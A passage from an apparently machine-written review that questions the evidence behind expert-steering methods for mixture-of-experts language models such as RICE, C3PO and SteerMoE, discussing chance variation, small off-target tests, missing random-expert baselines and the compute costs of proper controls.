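|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 73.3 | 82.7 → 82.1 |

On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 gains three problems under greedy decoding. Even if the edit broke no correct answers, the exact test described earlier would give a p-value of 12.5%. When 16 answers are sampled per problem, the gain disappears in both models. Qwen3's greedy score before the edit was 16 points below its sampled average, so it could easily have risen by chance.

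Wang and colleagues suggest that sampling dilutes the effect of RICE. That is possible, but chance variation between single runs is a simpler explanation. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues describe "noticeable and consistent improvements" in accuracy but do not mention the difference.

The gain under greedy decoding also disappeared when Wang and colleagues rescaled the gate weights to sum to one again after the multiplication. DeepSeek-R1 then scored 63.3% on AIME 2025, the same as before the edit. Any benefit may depend on making the layer's output larger, which a random pair of experts matched for magnitude would also do.

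The off-target tests are small. On 50 instructions from the ArenaHard benchmark, the score rose from 91% to 92%. If 10% of the outcomes flipped, a 95% interval would extend about nine points in each direction, so even a serious loss could go unnoticed. On graduate-level science questions, physics accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.5%, chemistry rose from 49.5% to 50.4% and biology stayed the same. A different pair, chosen on chemistry questions, lowered biology from 79.0% to 68.4%, a difference of only two questions if the biology part has 19, as the percentages suggest. The researchers did not report any of these tests for the random pair.

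### Borrowed routes and chosen layers

*C3PO* (2025) adjusts the routing weights separately for each new question, using the weights from questions that the model has answered correctly. In the version that Su and colleagues used as the main baseline for *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, it averages the weights from similar questions and blends the result with the new question's own weights. They drew 100 correctly answered examples from each source dataset.

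In the *C3PO* experiments on OLMoE, adjusting only the last five layers gave higher accuracy than adjusting all 16 or adjusting the first two and last three. The second comparison keeps the number of layers the same, so it supports the claim that the position of the edit matters, but it doesn't show that the last layers contain the experts responsible for correct answers. OLMoE's last layer is unusually sensitive to edits, so changes of any kind may have more effect there.

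Within the chosen layers, the gain was greatest with eight adjusted experts and levelled off at 20, out of 64 per layer. This finding helps save computation. To show that those experts are the right ones, researchers would have to try adjusting the same number of other experts with similar gate weights. They could test the borrowed routes similarly, by taking routes from unrelated questions or from similar questions that the model got wrong. If both kinds of route helped as much as the original ones, neither the similarity of the questions nor the correct answers would explain the gain.

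*Rewiring Experts on the Fly* does include a random baseline. As described earlier, randomly selected layers did worse than the chosen ones. Because the method adjusts scores throughout a layer, this result tests the choice of layers, not the choice of experts. The paper mainly claims that its method is useful and, unlike *C3PO*, needs no examples with known answers. The comparison with *C3PO* is more relevant to that claim than a comparison with random experts would be.

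### Two older warnings

Early demonstrations of steering with experts often consisted of examples. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows hand-picked cases in which an expert steers the text that a language model writes. The researchers acknowledge that many experts did not steer in this way. Such examples prove that steering can happen, but not that it happens more often than chance. If 1% of 1,000 experts seem to steer the text by accident, a researcher who looks through them all will find ten good examples. Counting successes among randomly drawn experts would have shown how typical the examples were.

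*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already compared chosen single neurons with random ones. It studied GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, each naming a concept that supposedly activates the neuron. Intervening on neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as well as intervening on random neurons. The descriptions came from observing when neurons were active, much as risk difference and nPMI come from observing when experts run. Neurons are much smaller than experts, so chosen experts may still pass the same test, but the result shows that a convincing description does not make the test unnecessary.

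### What does a useful method have to prove?

A developer who wants a model to follow documents can use SteerMoE without knowing why it works, as long as the edited model does better on new documents and its losses on other tasks are acceptable. It would be unreasonable to reject the method because another set of experts might have worked equally well.

Claims that an edit is useful need a different comparison, with the easiest alternative. With greedy decoding, RICE scored 73.3% on AIME 2025. Two simpler methods got the same score. One added a few lines to the prompt asking DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea before moving on, and the other made the model less likely to write words such as "Alternatively". RICE did better than both on AIME 2024, but Wang and colleagues had tuned it on that test. A random baseline can also matter for usefulness, because if random experts work just as well, nobody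 needs to search for special ones.

The choice of experts matters when someone relies on the explanation. A developer might delete the experts supposedly responsible for an ability to remove it, or monitor them to detect when the model uses it. Both plans could fail if the original edit worked by disturbing the model in general.

Limited compute is a fair reason to omit some controls, but not all of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues ran it on 16 specialised processors. They say *C3PO* is impractical for a model of this size. Testing 19 random pairs at a single multiplier, enough for a p-value of 0.05, would take 570 answers to the 30 problems. Their search over experts and multipliers, together with the random pair, had already taken 1,620 answers. Counting how often each expert runs would have taken little extra compute, since they had already recorded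 the routing to rank the experts.

Giving every random pair its own search takes much more compute. Repeating all 45 settings 19 times would require 25,650 answers, or about 230 million tokens at 9,000 per answer. Researchers without that much compute could run the full set of controls on a smaller model, or test the chosen setting on new problems and claim only that it works. Wang and colleagues partly limit their claim by calling their "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct, but they also describe these experts as directing the model's reasoning. The claim "Amplifying these two experts raised accuracy" would require only a gain that holds up on new problems, without a comparison to random experts.
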